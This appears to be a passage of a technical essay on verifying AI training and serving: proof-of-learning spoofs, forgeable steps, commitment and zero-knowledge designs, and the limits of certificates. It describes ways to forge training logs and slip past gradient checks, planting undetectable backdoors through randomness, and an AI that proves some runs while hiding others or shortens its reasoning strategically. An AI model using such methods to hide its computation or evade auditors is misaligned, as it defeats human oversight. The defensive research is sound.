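‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

In the near-zero attack, g′ is almost zero, so the tolerance is too, and the interval fails. With α = 1, the rule rejected that attack and Zhang's. It also accepted an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, in all five runs. This is the best of the repairs to the tolerance, but it is still loose, because with α = 1 the two changes can point almost 60 degrees apart and still pass. Fang and colleagues don't claim that the rule is optimal, and they leave open whether an attacker could get around even an optimal one.

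If the true owner files a timestamped log before anyone steals the model, a thief can't copy the log and claim to have been first. But timestamps don't help a regulator check whether a declared run took place, since there is usually no rival log to compare. The regulator also faces a better-equipped forger, because a developer misrepresenting its own training run has the seeds, the order of the batches and every genuine checkpoint. In all these tests the forger was a thief who lacked the seeds and the batch order.

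### Genuine steps that lead to a known model

Even if a verifier could detect every false step, the scheme would fail if a forger could produce a log of genuine training steps that ends at the stolen weights without doing as much computation as training takes. Such a shortcut is easy to imagine for the regularized logistic regressions in the last section, where all the good models lie close together, but independent runs of a deep network end far apart. The weights of two ResNet-20 models trained by the same recipe were 71.5 apart, although each weight vector was only about 55.5 long.

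Fang and colleagues tried several ways to steer genuine training steps toward a stolen model. They tested each training picture and found none whose gradient step moved the forger's model closer to the stolen one, either at the start or after 200 epochs, so reordering the batches was unlikely to work. When they created artificial data instead, the ordinary training objective conflicted with the goal of moving closer to the stolen model. A modified optimizer reduced the distance steadily, but after as much computation as honest training, the forger's model was still far from the stolen one.

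They believe that no efficient method exists at present, but say that their experiments can't rule one out and that progress in the theory of learning might produce one.

### Histories that fit equally well

A developer may also want to lie about the data behind a model that it really trained, for example to hide that it used copyrighted books. It then needs a second history for the same weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition for a valid log formally. A log is a sequence of pairs (θᵢ, xᵢ) of weights and data, and it is valid if, for every i,

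d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where g is the training rule, d a distance and ε the tolerance. Nothing in this condition says that only one sequence of data fits a given sequence of weights.

A model with a single weight θ shows how different data can produce the same training step. Suppose the loss on an example x is (θ − x)², θ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. A step on the batch {1, 5} moves θ to 0.6, and so does a step on {2, 4}, because the gradient depends on the batch only through its average, which is 3 in both cases. A developer that trained on 1 and 5 can therefore log 2 and 4, and the verifier will reproduce the step exactly. Researchers call such a step *forgeable*.

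Hashing the data doesn't prevent this, because the developer can choose which data to list in the log after seeing the weights. Fang and colleagues mention that several datasets can produce the same update, and regard the hashes as a protection against that problem. The hashes do stop the developer from changing the listed data after it files the log.

In a large network, a substitute batch is much harder to find because it has to reproduce the change in every weight at once. Fang and colleagues, discussing a related attack, argue that a CIFAR picture has only 3,072 numbers while ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. This comparison is less reassuring for a full batch, since 128 pictures contain 393,216 numbers. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) offers better evidence. It gives conditions, which can be quickly tested on a checkpoint, under which no other set of examples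 could have produced the same weights at that step. The conditions held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled.

These conditions are for exactly equal weights, but a PoL verifier also accepts weights that are close. In the one-weight model, the batch {2, 4.05} moves θ to 0.605, so a verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept this batch too. A log that passes therefore shows that the listed data could have produced the weights to within the tolerance, but it doesn't show that the developer used that data.

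### Choosing between rival records

Later work changed what the verifier compares. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) studies disputes in which several parties submit training records for the same model. Some earlier schemes repeat training steps, as PoL does, while others only examine statistics of the checkpoints so that the owner can keep its data private. Chang and colleagues broke one of the statistical schemes with a slightly modified known attack. The scheme had assumed that a thief has at most about a tenth as much data as the owner, but they let the thief have all of the owner's data, since many models are trained on public data.

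Chang and colleagues then tried to describe all practical attacks at once. A forger can manipulate the training algorithm, for example by adding a term to the loss that pulls the weights toward the stolen model, or invent the checkpoints and leave the data unexplained. In an honest run, the data largely determine where the weights go, while in a run with a manipulated algorithm, the weights move toward the stolen model whatever the data are. They express this as the inequality I(D; T) > I(D′; T′), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, D and T are the honest data and sequence of checkpoints, and D′ and T′ are the forger's.

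Mutual information is impractical to measure directly for millions of weights, so Chang and colleagues' verifier uses a substitute. For each record, it creates artificial examples such that training on them moves a model from one logged checkpoint to near a later one. It then trains new models on these examples, tests them on a small set of real data, and picks the record whose examples produce the most accurate models. In their experiments, the method identified the true owner against all the attacks they simulated, including those that had defeated earlier schemes, and it worked better for larger models and more complex data.

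Their analysis depends on two assumptions about computation. The first is that a forger can't find a training method that takes less computation than the owner's, unless the method has the stolen model built into it. The second is that finding data that produce a given weight update takes more work than computing the update, unless the algorithm gives the same update for any data. They support the second by arguing that checking an answer usually takes less work than finding it. Both assumptions are plausible but unproven, so the theorem has the same kind of support as the 2021 conjecture.

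The method also needs an honest competitor, and a regulator who receives a record from a single developer has nothing to rank it against. Chang and colleagues let provers submit the training algorithm as a program whose inner workings the verifier can't inspect, because rewriting every submitted algorithm would be too much work for a patent office. Jia and colleagues had allowed only algorithms from a known list. This difference matters less for a regulator with a few large training runs to audit, who could require an algorithm from such a list, or readable code, and so prevent attacks that hide the stolen model inside the algorithm.

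### Checking gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which considers a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune an open model, identifies another weakness in PoL's tolerance. A single distance does not show how the error is spread across the weights. If rounding changes each of a million weights by 0.001, the Euclidean distance is 1. A cheat that changes one weight by 1 and leaves the others alone produces the same distance, so a tolerance wide enough for the honest run would accept a change a thousand times larger than that weight's normal error.

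In OVIG, the provider commits to its checkpoints before anyone knows which parts of the run will be checked. A committee then repeats randomly chosen intervals. OVIG compares the gradients from the two runs and examines how the differences are spread over the weights. It sets the limits on these differences beforehand by running the declared training on different GPUs.

Su and colleagues tested skipped data, outdated gradients, lower precision and tampered inputs, as well as a provider that knew the limits and steered its gradients within them to change particular predictions. This last attack could succeed while leaving benchmark scores almost unchanged, and it got past PoL in at least one setting, even with intervals of a single step. OVIG let none of the tested attacks through, even with intervals of 2,000 steps, and increasing the interval from 1 to 2,000 reduced the stored evidence by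 a factor of 1,996. With fixed training settings, it rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals. Total computation was 14.3% higher than for training without checks.

This low overhead depends on checking only part of the run and on punishing cheating heavily enough to deter it. The provider leaves a deposit and forfeits it if a check fails. That may deter a contractor who wants to be paid, but a government that expects to gain a military advantage would probably accept the loss. The committee also needs an honest majority. OVIG is designed to catch only cheating that shows up in the gradients, and it doesn't cover attacks on the running averages that optimizers keep.

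### An empirical cost argument is not a soundness proof

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes making proof of learning robust against attackers as unfinished work. Robustness is hard to establish because the scheme has no soundness proof like the one for sum-check, which covers every strategy a cheating prover might try, including ones nobody has thought of. Jia and colleagues instead supported their claim with a list of strategies that had failed. In the 17 months after they published it, the least computation known to be enough for a fake fell from at least as much as training to about one forward pass per checkpoint. The good results for OVIG and for the method of Chang and colleagues also come from lists of attacks, though longer ones.

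Practical cryptographic certificates rely on unproven assumptions too, but their security proofs show, at least in an idealized model, that forging a certificate requires breaking one of those assumptions. Failed attacks on a hash function are therefore evidence for the security of every certificate that uses it. PoL has no such proof, and the spoof that used a near-zero learning rate showed that a forger doesn't need to solve any particular hard problem.

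Fang and colleagues tried to work out what a proof of PoL's robustness would require, and each part led to an open question about how neural networks learn. The verifier would need to know how rounding noise behaves at every step to set the tightest safe tolerance. If it repeats only some steps, it would need a way to choose them so that their validity implies the validity of the others. And someone would have to prove that knowing a trained model doesn't reduce the computation needed to find a genuine training path to it. They conclude that provable robustness has to wait for a better theory of optimization, and suggest relying more on cryptographic commitments in the meantime. Until that theory exists, the computation needed to fake a log depends on the best attack anyone has found, which may be unpublished.

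## Committing to a large training run while it happens

A forger who writes a training log after the event already knows the final weights and can search for a history that leads to them, as the spoofers of proof of learning did. A developer that has to publish commitments during the run can't do this, because it doesn't yet know where the weights will end up. Random checks are also harder to evade if the auditor picks them only after the commitments are final. A design that takes both precautions works in this order:

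1. Before training, the developer commits to its training rules, its data and the initial weights. The auditor draws a secret random seed and commits to that.
2. During training, the developer publishes a commitment to each step. Each one includes a hash of the one before, so changing an early step would change every later hash.
3. After the last step, the auditor signs the final hash, which freezes the record.
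4. The auditor opens its seed, which determines the steps to check.
5. The developer opens its commitments for those steps, or proves that the steps are correct.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the developer fakes 1,000 of them. An auditor who checks 1,000 random steps misses every fake about once in 23,000 tries. If only one step is false, the same 1,000 checks find it 1% of the time. A developer that knew in advance the random seed used to choose the steps could do those 1,000 honestly and fake the other 99,000. The auditor commits to the seed beforehand so that it can't pick the steps after seeing the record. The auditor also has to treat a missing opening as a failed check, since otherwise the developer could claim to have lost the data for any step that would expose it.

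### Fixing the data before the weights exist

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. Firmware on each AI chip saves a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's calculations, and stores a hash of the copy for an inspector to collect. The developer must account for the weights behind each hash with a *training transcript*, which contains the training settings, the data in order and the intermediate checkpoints.

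Shavit suggests that the firmware also log a hash of the settings and data when the run starts. To fake the training history, a developer would then have to commit to settings and data that lead to a snapshot the chip has not taken yet. The rules would require the initial weights to come from a public random generator with a short seed. Otherwise a developer could report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one stopped.

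A state might use more computation to forge its transcript than the training took, and proof of learning was not meant to prevent that. Shavit tested none of the design and left open how to check transcripts securely under these conditions, but did calculate how many chips to inspect. For a developer with 100,000 H100 GPUs, an inspector would examine about 770 randomly chosen chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days of its end, a run that reached twice a limit of 10²⁵ operations. This assumes a complete register of the developer's chips.

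Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed the idea into a protocol for the data and tried it out. Under a *proof of training data*, the verifier should accept a dataset only if it is the one that produced the weights, whatever feasible amount of computation a forger spends. The developer must use the random seed

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r),

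where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples.

In the one-weight model of the last section, a developer that trained on the batch {1, 5} could log {2, 4} instead, because both produce the same step. Here the substitution would change the seed, and with it the initial weights and every batch, so the logged checkpoints would no longer match the logged data. The seed also stops a forger from designing examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, since the forger can't tell what the weights will be when training reaches a given example. The developer still chooses r, so it can try several seeds.

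The auditor still has to establish that the checkpoints came from the declared data in the declared order. Repeating the training between two checkpoints settles this but takes too much computation to do everywhere, so Choi and colleagues looked for a quicker test that could cover the whole run. They used the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than other text. For an example d and a checkpoint W, let

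M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

On average, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fades. Choi and colleagues found this in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. They also found it in Pythia, a family of open models with a published data order, where the effect was clearer in the larger models. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the training computation.

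The same measure can detect skipped data. Suppose 10% of held-out texts show a jump below some value. Skipped examples should behave like held-out texts, so about 10% of them should also fall below that value. If 5% of all the examples the developer claims to have used fall below it, the developer skipped at most half of them. In tests on GPT-2, this bound distinguished honest segments even from segments where the developer skipped 5% of the data.

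The memorization test also exposed a log that joined two separate runs, because the model showed no memory of the data from before the join, and it exposed checkpoints fabricated by averaging two real ones. It can't detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Extra data does make the weights move farther than usual, and repeating a suspicious segment of training confirmed the cheating even when the addition was only 5% computer code. But an attacker who adds a modest amount of data in a few segments would escape detection, and one who temporarily lowers the learning rate to hide the larger movement might too. The verifier also sees all the data and weights unless both parties do the checking on a computer they trust. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the seed needs a dataset that exists before training, and in reinforcement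 learning the model produces much of its own training data.

### A blueprint for proving sampled steps

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes combining commitments made during the run with succinct proofs of sampled steps. The plan covers *dense pre-training*. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a fixed body of text, and a dense model uses all its weights on every token. The paper presents calculations for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights.

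1. The developer writes a machine-readable specification of one training step. It lists the layers, the number formats, the order in which the GPUs add numbers, the rule for drawing batches and the random seeds. The developer publishes a single hash that covers the specification, the Merkle root of the data and the root of the initial weights. The specification itself stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This *genesis proof* shows that the specification describes code that actually runs on the developer's machines.
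3. At every step of the real run, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six arrays of numbers in each layer: the layer's input and output, the three inputs to the attention calculation, and its output. The developer publishes the roots as a chain of hashes.
4. After the auditor freezes the chain and opens its seed, the seed selects steps, layers and individual entries. The developer reloads the weights for each chosen step, repeats the step on its GPUs, and passes the values to a zkVM.
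5. A public program inside the zkVM checks that each value belongs to its committed root, then recomputes the selected entries. Recursion combines the proofs into one of about 200 kilobytes.

Step 4 requires the developer to have kept the old weights. One copy takes up 810 gigabytes, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan storage for only the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. To sample the whole run at the end, the developer would have to keep all the weights or be able to recreate them exactly from saved checkpoints. Alternatively, the auditor can commit to a separate seed for each stretch of the run and issue that stretch's challenges before the developer deletes the weights.

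This prover is meant to prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU did, whereas earlier provers for training replaced the network with an integer approximation. Special circuits in the zkVM split each bf16 or 32-bit number into its sign, exponent and digits, and express the rounding rules as equations. A single multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. Sum-check and Freivalds' test would need far fewer, but the GPU's rounding breaks the exact algebra they depend on. The program therefore recomputes random entries of each matrix product, and each entry requires a long chain of additions. With 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of a matrix is about 10⁻²⁰. An error in only a handful of entries would usually go undetected.

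The developer can also commit to a limit on its total computation. Each step's proof then adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still within the limit. Cheating on this claim is fairly easy to detect. If the model were wider than declared, the Merkle tree of its weights would have the wrong shape. If the developer used ten times the declared data, about 90% of the batches would contain uncommitted examples, and checking two random batches would catch this about 99% of the time.

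### What the low estimate leaves unproved

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add about 2 to 10% to a training run that costs $100 million.

| Component | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a much smaller model |
| Hashing six arrays per layer | 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimate for an optimized routine; an existing version adds 1.6 to 3.3% |
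| Storing 100 copies of the weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving the sampled checks | About 0.3% | Estimate |

They contrast this with an estimate of roughly 500,000-fold overhead, which Baker and colleagues reported in a 2025 study of verification for AI agreements. Both figures are estimates, and most of the gap comes from proving much less rather than from proving faster. By the blueprint's numbers, proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, even with only random entries recomputed. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training.

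The 0.3% pays for proving ten full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks, mostly of single operations. If a cheat affects 1% of steps, ten randomly chosen full steps have about a 90% chance of missing it, and a single-operation check catches it only if it covers the affected operation. Proving 1,000 random steps in full would cut the chance of missing it to about 1 in 23,000, but would cost $14 million, more than the entire 2 to 10%. The small budget is better suited to checking the limit on total computation, which takes only a few well-chosen checks.

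The proving estimates also assume that a GPU can handle about a million equations per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. That timeline depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done. If that is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

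### Making GPU arithmetic repeatable

Like refereed delegation, the blueprint compares hashes, so it requires *determinism*, meaning that repeating a step gives exactly the same bits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much fixing the order of the GPUs' additions slows training, using a Llama model with seven billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. Each step took 1.6% longer at a text length of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer at 4,096 and 8.2% longer at 8,192. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the backward pass through attention, where the deterministic routine by itself takes 23 to 82% longer than the normal one. Because the slowdown grows with text length, it could well exceed the top of the estimated range on longer texts.

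The tests used only one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Large runs often also split individual matrices across the GPUs within a server, which then have to add up their partial results after every layer. The standard library can add them in a fixed order, but doing so cuts transfer speed by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a custom routine to avoid this loss but have not built it.

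The plan also leaves out three common features of frontier training. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router network decides during the run which experts process each token, and the developer would have to commit to those choices and prove them too. In reinforcement learning, a proof would have to show that the committed model wrote the texts it then learned from. A run spread over several data centers would need agreement on who monitors links that belong to different parties. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard all three as additions to the existing design, but they acknowledge that mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning are increasingly important for the strongest models. The current design would therefore cover only part of how many such models are made.

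### Checking updates during the run

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a working system for a different purpose. They want researchers to be able to prove which data they used, so that reviewers don't have to repeat expensive training runs. In their September 2026 paper, the checks happen during training, on the trainer's own machine. For each update, the system does the following:

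1. It records a short fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer's running averages, and a hash of the batch.
2. After the update, it records the fingerprint and hash of the new weights and averages.
3. It hashes these records together with secret material and a single-use number for the run. The result decides, with a 1% chance, whether to check the update.
4. If so, it repeats the update from the same starting point and compares the results.

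The trainer commits to each update before learning whether the system will check it, so the trainer can't be honest only on the updates that get checked.

Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, thin matrix and hashes the much smaller product. If the thin matrix has ten columns, a forger who alters a row of weights must change at least 11 of them to keep the product the same. When the system checks an update, it also compares one randomly chosen weight, and this comparison is more likely to expose a change that affects many weights.

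An undeclared batch normally alters the fingerprint or the optimizer's averages, so any check of that update exposes it. If 1% of updates are checked, a trainer who makes 100 such updates escapes detection about 37% of the time, and one who makes 500 escapes less than 1% of the time. The soundness theorem must also cover a forger who changes just enough weights in one row to leave the fingerprint intact. For a model with two billion weights and a ten-column fingerprint, the theorem guarantees only about a 1-in-18-billion chance of catching each of that forger's updates.

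The evidence that such changes are harmless is experimental. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's predictions on chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint the same, but every meaningful change in behavior was still detectable from the fingerprint. In a separate test, the changes that went undetected had almost no effect on the model's output.

The theorem assumes that the hash functions and signatures are secure and that the verifier has the initial weights. It also assumes that the verifier allows only one attempt per single-use number and counts an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a trainer could start again whenever it failed a check. The most demanding assumption is that a trusted component on the trainer's machine does the hashing and keeps the secrets. In theory this component could be a zkVM. To make the system fast enough, Liu and Sharma instead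 used an obfuscated program and assumed that the trainer can't reverse-engineer or imitate it. They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a record, and it failed, though they don't claim that the program is fully secure. This may be enough for a research leaderboard, but a state that controls the machine could spend far more than eight hours trying to forge a record.

Liu and Sharma ran the system on models with 100 million to two billion weights. With 1% of updates checked, training a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system almost always detected inserted, removed and substituted data in amounts large enough to plant harmful behavior in a model. In the same comparison, the memorization test of Choi and colleagues often missed inserted data. The 19% slowdown is higher than the blueprint's estimate,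 but it was measured on a complete system. However, the model was 200 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

In OVIG, the June 2026 system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, the provider doesn't have to commit to anything until training ends. The customer reduces the risk of this by publishing the initial model, the data, the batch order and the seeds beforehand. The choice of intervals to check depends on the Merkle root of the provider's checkpoints and on a public random value that appears later. OVIG doesn't need deterministic arithmetic, and Su and colleagues report that it adds about a fifth as much computation as a scheme that does. Their attack that steers gradients within the permitted limits also got past the memorization test in at least one setting.

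### A consistent record of a run that never happened

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise an objection to their own design. The developer makes every commitment, and each check compares one commitment with another, so a developer could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. Random sampling doesn't solve this, since the sampled values would agree with each other.

Their remedy is a second record, made by a device that belongs to the auditor. In a large run, the servers exchange activations and gradients at every step, and the device hashes this traffic as it passes between them. When a challenge concerns a value that crossed the network, the proof has to show that the same value appears under both the developer's root and the device's root. To fake the run, the developer would then have to send the right numbers between its servers at the right time. The device also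 counts the exchanges, so it would detect training beyond the declared number of steps.

The auditor's own device, Shavit's chip firmware and the trusted program in Training Witnesses all serve the same purpose, and each works only if the developer can't tamper with it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version that uses network cards with signed firmware. It could run on existing clusters, but they consider it weaker against an attacker who can alter the firmware or the supply chain. They recommend the auditor's own device for agreements that must withstand well-resourced adversaries.

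Neither version is ready. There is no stable public description of how numbers in a GPU's memory correspond to bytes on the network, so the auditor can't yet match the two records reliably. An openly designed device would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second. Even a perfect device would cover only the traffic between servers. GPUs in the same server exchange data over their own links, so the auditor would still have only the developer's commitments for those exchanges.

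## What a valid certificate shows about an agreed process

Suppose someone solves the problems above, and a developer can prove a whole training run at a price it is willing to pay. The developer signs an agreement with a regulator to train a model on dataset D, by procedure P, for at most T steps, and then to serve only the resulting weights. Two rival states could sign the same agreement.

### Covering each clause

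One recursive proof of training can cover the first three clauses if its public statement also includes the number of steps and a hash of the specification of P. We write C for the proof's commitment to the final weights. The fourth clause needs proofs of inference, whose statements also contain a weight commitment.

| Clause | Proof | What the verifier compares |
|---|---|---|
| Train on D | Training | The data commitment with the root of the agreed dataset |
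| By procedure P | Training | The hash with that of the agreed specification, and the seed with the one the auditor issued |
| For at most T steps | Training | The step count with T |
| Serve only the resulting weights | Inference | The weight commitment with C |

P must fix more than the update rule. If it leaves the batch size open, the developer can stay within T steps and process ten times as much text in each one. P must also fix the initial weights, or the developer could train on private data first, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out.

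Neither kind of proof is much use to a customer on its own. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) observe in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a training proof confirms only that a model trained by the agreed process exists, and an inference proof confirms only that some model gives this reply. A shared commitment C, which is a hash of the weights, links the two. Both are proofs of knowledge, so an extractor could recover a set of weights from each, and both sets would match C. If the sets differed, the prover would have found two inputs with the same hash, which nobody can do in practice. The weights used to produce the customer's reply are therefore the ones that came out of the training run.

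ZkAudit, the two-stage system that Allen and colleagues describe, already works this way for small models. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the trainer publishes its data commitments in sorted order and takes the order of training from a public source of random bits. The circuit for every later proof hashes the weights and compares the result with the published commitment. An audit cost as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The proofs reveal the model's architecture, which many developers also keep secret. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check such proofs privately and issue its own certificate, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

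For large models, the commitments in the training and inference proofs usually won't match, because the provers represent the weights differently. A training proof might commit to 16-bit numbers, while Sable commits to 8-bit integers that its conversion program has also rotated. The developer must then also prove that the served weights follow from the trained ones by an agreed conversion rule. One such proof per model is enough unless the commitment changes. FlashProve's commitment has to be replaced after about 16 million requests, and each new one would need another proof that the weights are still the same.

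Proving a weaker link between a model and its training data takes much less computation. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) considers a hospital that wants answers only from a model trained on approved records. An authority signs a description of the dataset, and each proof ties a reply to the committed weights and to that signed description. The system can produce a proof in under a second because it proves none of the training steps, which also means it can't support the clauses about P and T.

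### Possession of a trace

If every proof passes, the circuits are correct and the cryptographic assumptions hold, the regulator knows that the developer has had a complete record of a run that started from the seed's initial weights, used D in the required order, followed P and ended at the committed weights within T steps. The regulator also knows that each certified reply is consistent with those weights.

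A valid certificate doesn't show what the developer's computers did. Song describes the claim in FlashProve-Next as one about "possession of a compliant trace", not about which GPU executed what. Song adds that recomputing such a trace afterward takes at least as much computation as honest inference, so a provider can't save money that way. This addresses the concern of a customer who worries about paying for a large model and getting a small one, but not that of a regulator who worries about extra computation. A developer could spend ten months on a forbidden run, then one month on the agreed run, adding 10% to its bill, and hand over a valid certificate for the agreed run.

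*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) notes that a valid inference proof shows that a reply is consistent with the committed weights, but not how much computation the provider used to produce it.

The relation contains no date, but the auditor can narrow down when the run happened. If the auditor supplies part of the seed on March 1, the developer can't have started the run earlier, because it didn't know the initial weights or the batches. If the developer publishes C on May 1, the run was over by then. To learn which machines did the work, the auditor needs evidence from the hardware, such as the network device in the last section.

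A developer could also use one training run for several certificates. For example, a developer that must account for the use of two data centers could file a proof of the same run for each. The proofs hide the data and the weights, and the commitments contain fresh random salts, so the two proofs look unrelated. An auditor can prevent this reuse by issuing a different seed for each filing, since a single run can't start from both.

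The word "only" in the fourth clause raises a different problem because it covers every reply, including those without a proof. The provider could log each day's replies and publish the log's Merkle root. Customers could then check that the log includes their replies, and the auditor could demand proofs for random entries. But if the provider omits a reply and its recipient never checks, the omission goes unnoticed, and the company's own staff may use a different model without telling anyone.

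### Process and behavior

A developer can follow the agreement exactly and still end up with a model that behaves badly. If someone plants examples in D that teach harmful behavior, the training proof passes, because the developer did train on D. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list such poisoning among the limits of ZkAudit. The agreement also doesn't restrict what hidden instructions the provider puts before the customer's prompt.

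Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show that a trainer who uses the prescribed algorithm and data can still plant a backdoor by controlling the random numbers. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company runs the algorithm faithfully but draws its random numbers in a way that hides a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's decision by making a tiny change to a loan application. The bank can't detect this even with the full weights and training data, unless it can solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, those that use random cosine functions of the input and those with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. It is not known whether the result extends to deep networks.

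They name three remedies: the verifier supplies the randomness, the trainer proves that it sampled correctly, or several servers, at least one of which is honest, generate the random numbers together. The training relation in this agreement already includes the first if the auditor contributes to the seed.

Another of their constructions shows why behavioral tests can't replace the training proof. Using digital signatures, a trainer can alter any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. Practical testing therefore wouldn't expose the change, but a training proof would, because the altered weights wouldn't follow from P. Tests can catch bad behavior that the model learned from honest training, which the training proof doesn't check. An agreement that covers behavior needs both, and the commitment C can tie the test results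 to the model that customers use.

### When the prover is an AI system

If the party to an agreement is an AI system, its operator will normally be the prover. A language model can't access its own activations while it writes a reply, so the operator records them from GPU memory and computes the proof. The proof shows that the committed weights produced the reply. The AI itself doesn't attest to anything, and it can't stop the operator from running the same weights on other prompts.

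An AI could prove its own computation if the operator gave it a tool that reads the trace, or if it controlled the servers. Like any other provider, it could then prove some runs and not disclose others. Its proof would also always lag slightly, because the AI's request for the proof is computed after the trace that the proof covers. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes checking a system that one fully controls from checking a system that another actor operates and that only signals compliance. If an AI ran its own servers, its developer would face the second, harder task instead of the first.

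Several proposals have AI systems prove something other than their own computation. Self-proving models, which *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) both discuss, learn to convince a fixed checking program that an answer is correct. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), an agent submits each action with a proof that it satisfies a published policy, and the verifier can treat the agent as a black box. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) covers only the data that agents exchange and deliberately excludes the models. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) comes closer to proving the agent's own computation, using a zkVM to show that an agent runs committed program code, in a certified configuration, under an authenticated operator.

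A proof about the action is often enough. A bank that receives a payment order within its customer's limit has little reason to care which weights proposed it. These proofs help little when the concern is what the AI intends. Song excludes the case where a model strategically shortens its own reasoning, because the committed model did write the shorter text, so an honest proof of it will pass.

### Would the certificates support an agreement?

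The first argument for these proofs is that they can protect secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that human inspectors remember what they see, while both sides can inspect verification code down to the byte and confirm that it releases only the agreed result. Harack is discussing secure hardware in a jointly overseen data center, with commitments that tie the later checks to the original computation, but the argument applies at least as well to zero-knowledge proofs. Secrecy is also the usual excuse for refusing inspection. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* gives the example of cryptocurrency exchanges, which used to say they couldn't prove they held their customers' money without exposing trading strategies, until the industry developed a proof based on Merkle trees. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements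 on AI*, note that an agreement could treat refusal as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation does.

A certificate of the training process may be the only possible evidence that a developer followed a rule about data. Different data can produce the same weights, so examining a finished model cannot prove that its developer never trained on a particular book. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) therefore concludes that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed, and proposes verifiable computation as a way to check such a claim.

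Critics can accept all the mathematics and still object that the parties have proved the wrong statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes this point about computer-checked mathematics. In that setting, a person needs to confirm only that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. For a theorem this check is often short. But an agreement on AI is meant to achieve something more like "build nothing dangerous", and D, P and T are stand-ins for that goal. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that complying with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule serves its purpose. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects totals such as the number of training operations to reveal little about compliance with the rules that governments would want.

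This could go wrong with the step limit. Suppose D is secret and the regulator has seen only its commitment. The developer trains a large undeclared model, uses it to write much of D, and then trains the declared model on that text for T steps. Every proof passes, although much of the declared model's ability comes from computation that the step count leaves out. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on the contents of D, but they could not learn from any proof that they needed to.

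I think the critics are right about the step limit and mostly wrong about the other clauses. A cap on one declared run is a poor measure of what a developer can do, and proving it takes the most computation of any part of the agreement. A rule against using certain data is closer to what its supporters want, and it needs the training proof. The serving clause directly covers what customers and evaluators want to know, which is exactly which weights produce the answers. Many agreements would do better to drop the step limit T and require the developer to serve only weights that have passed stated tests. That needs a commitment and some inference proofs, but no proof of training.

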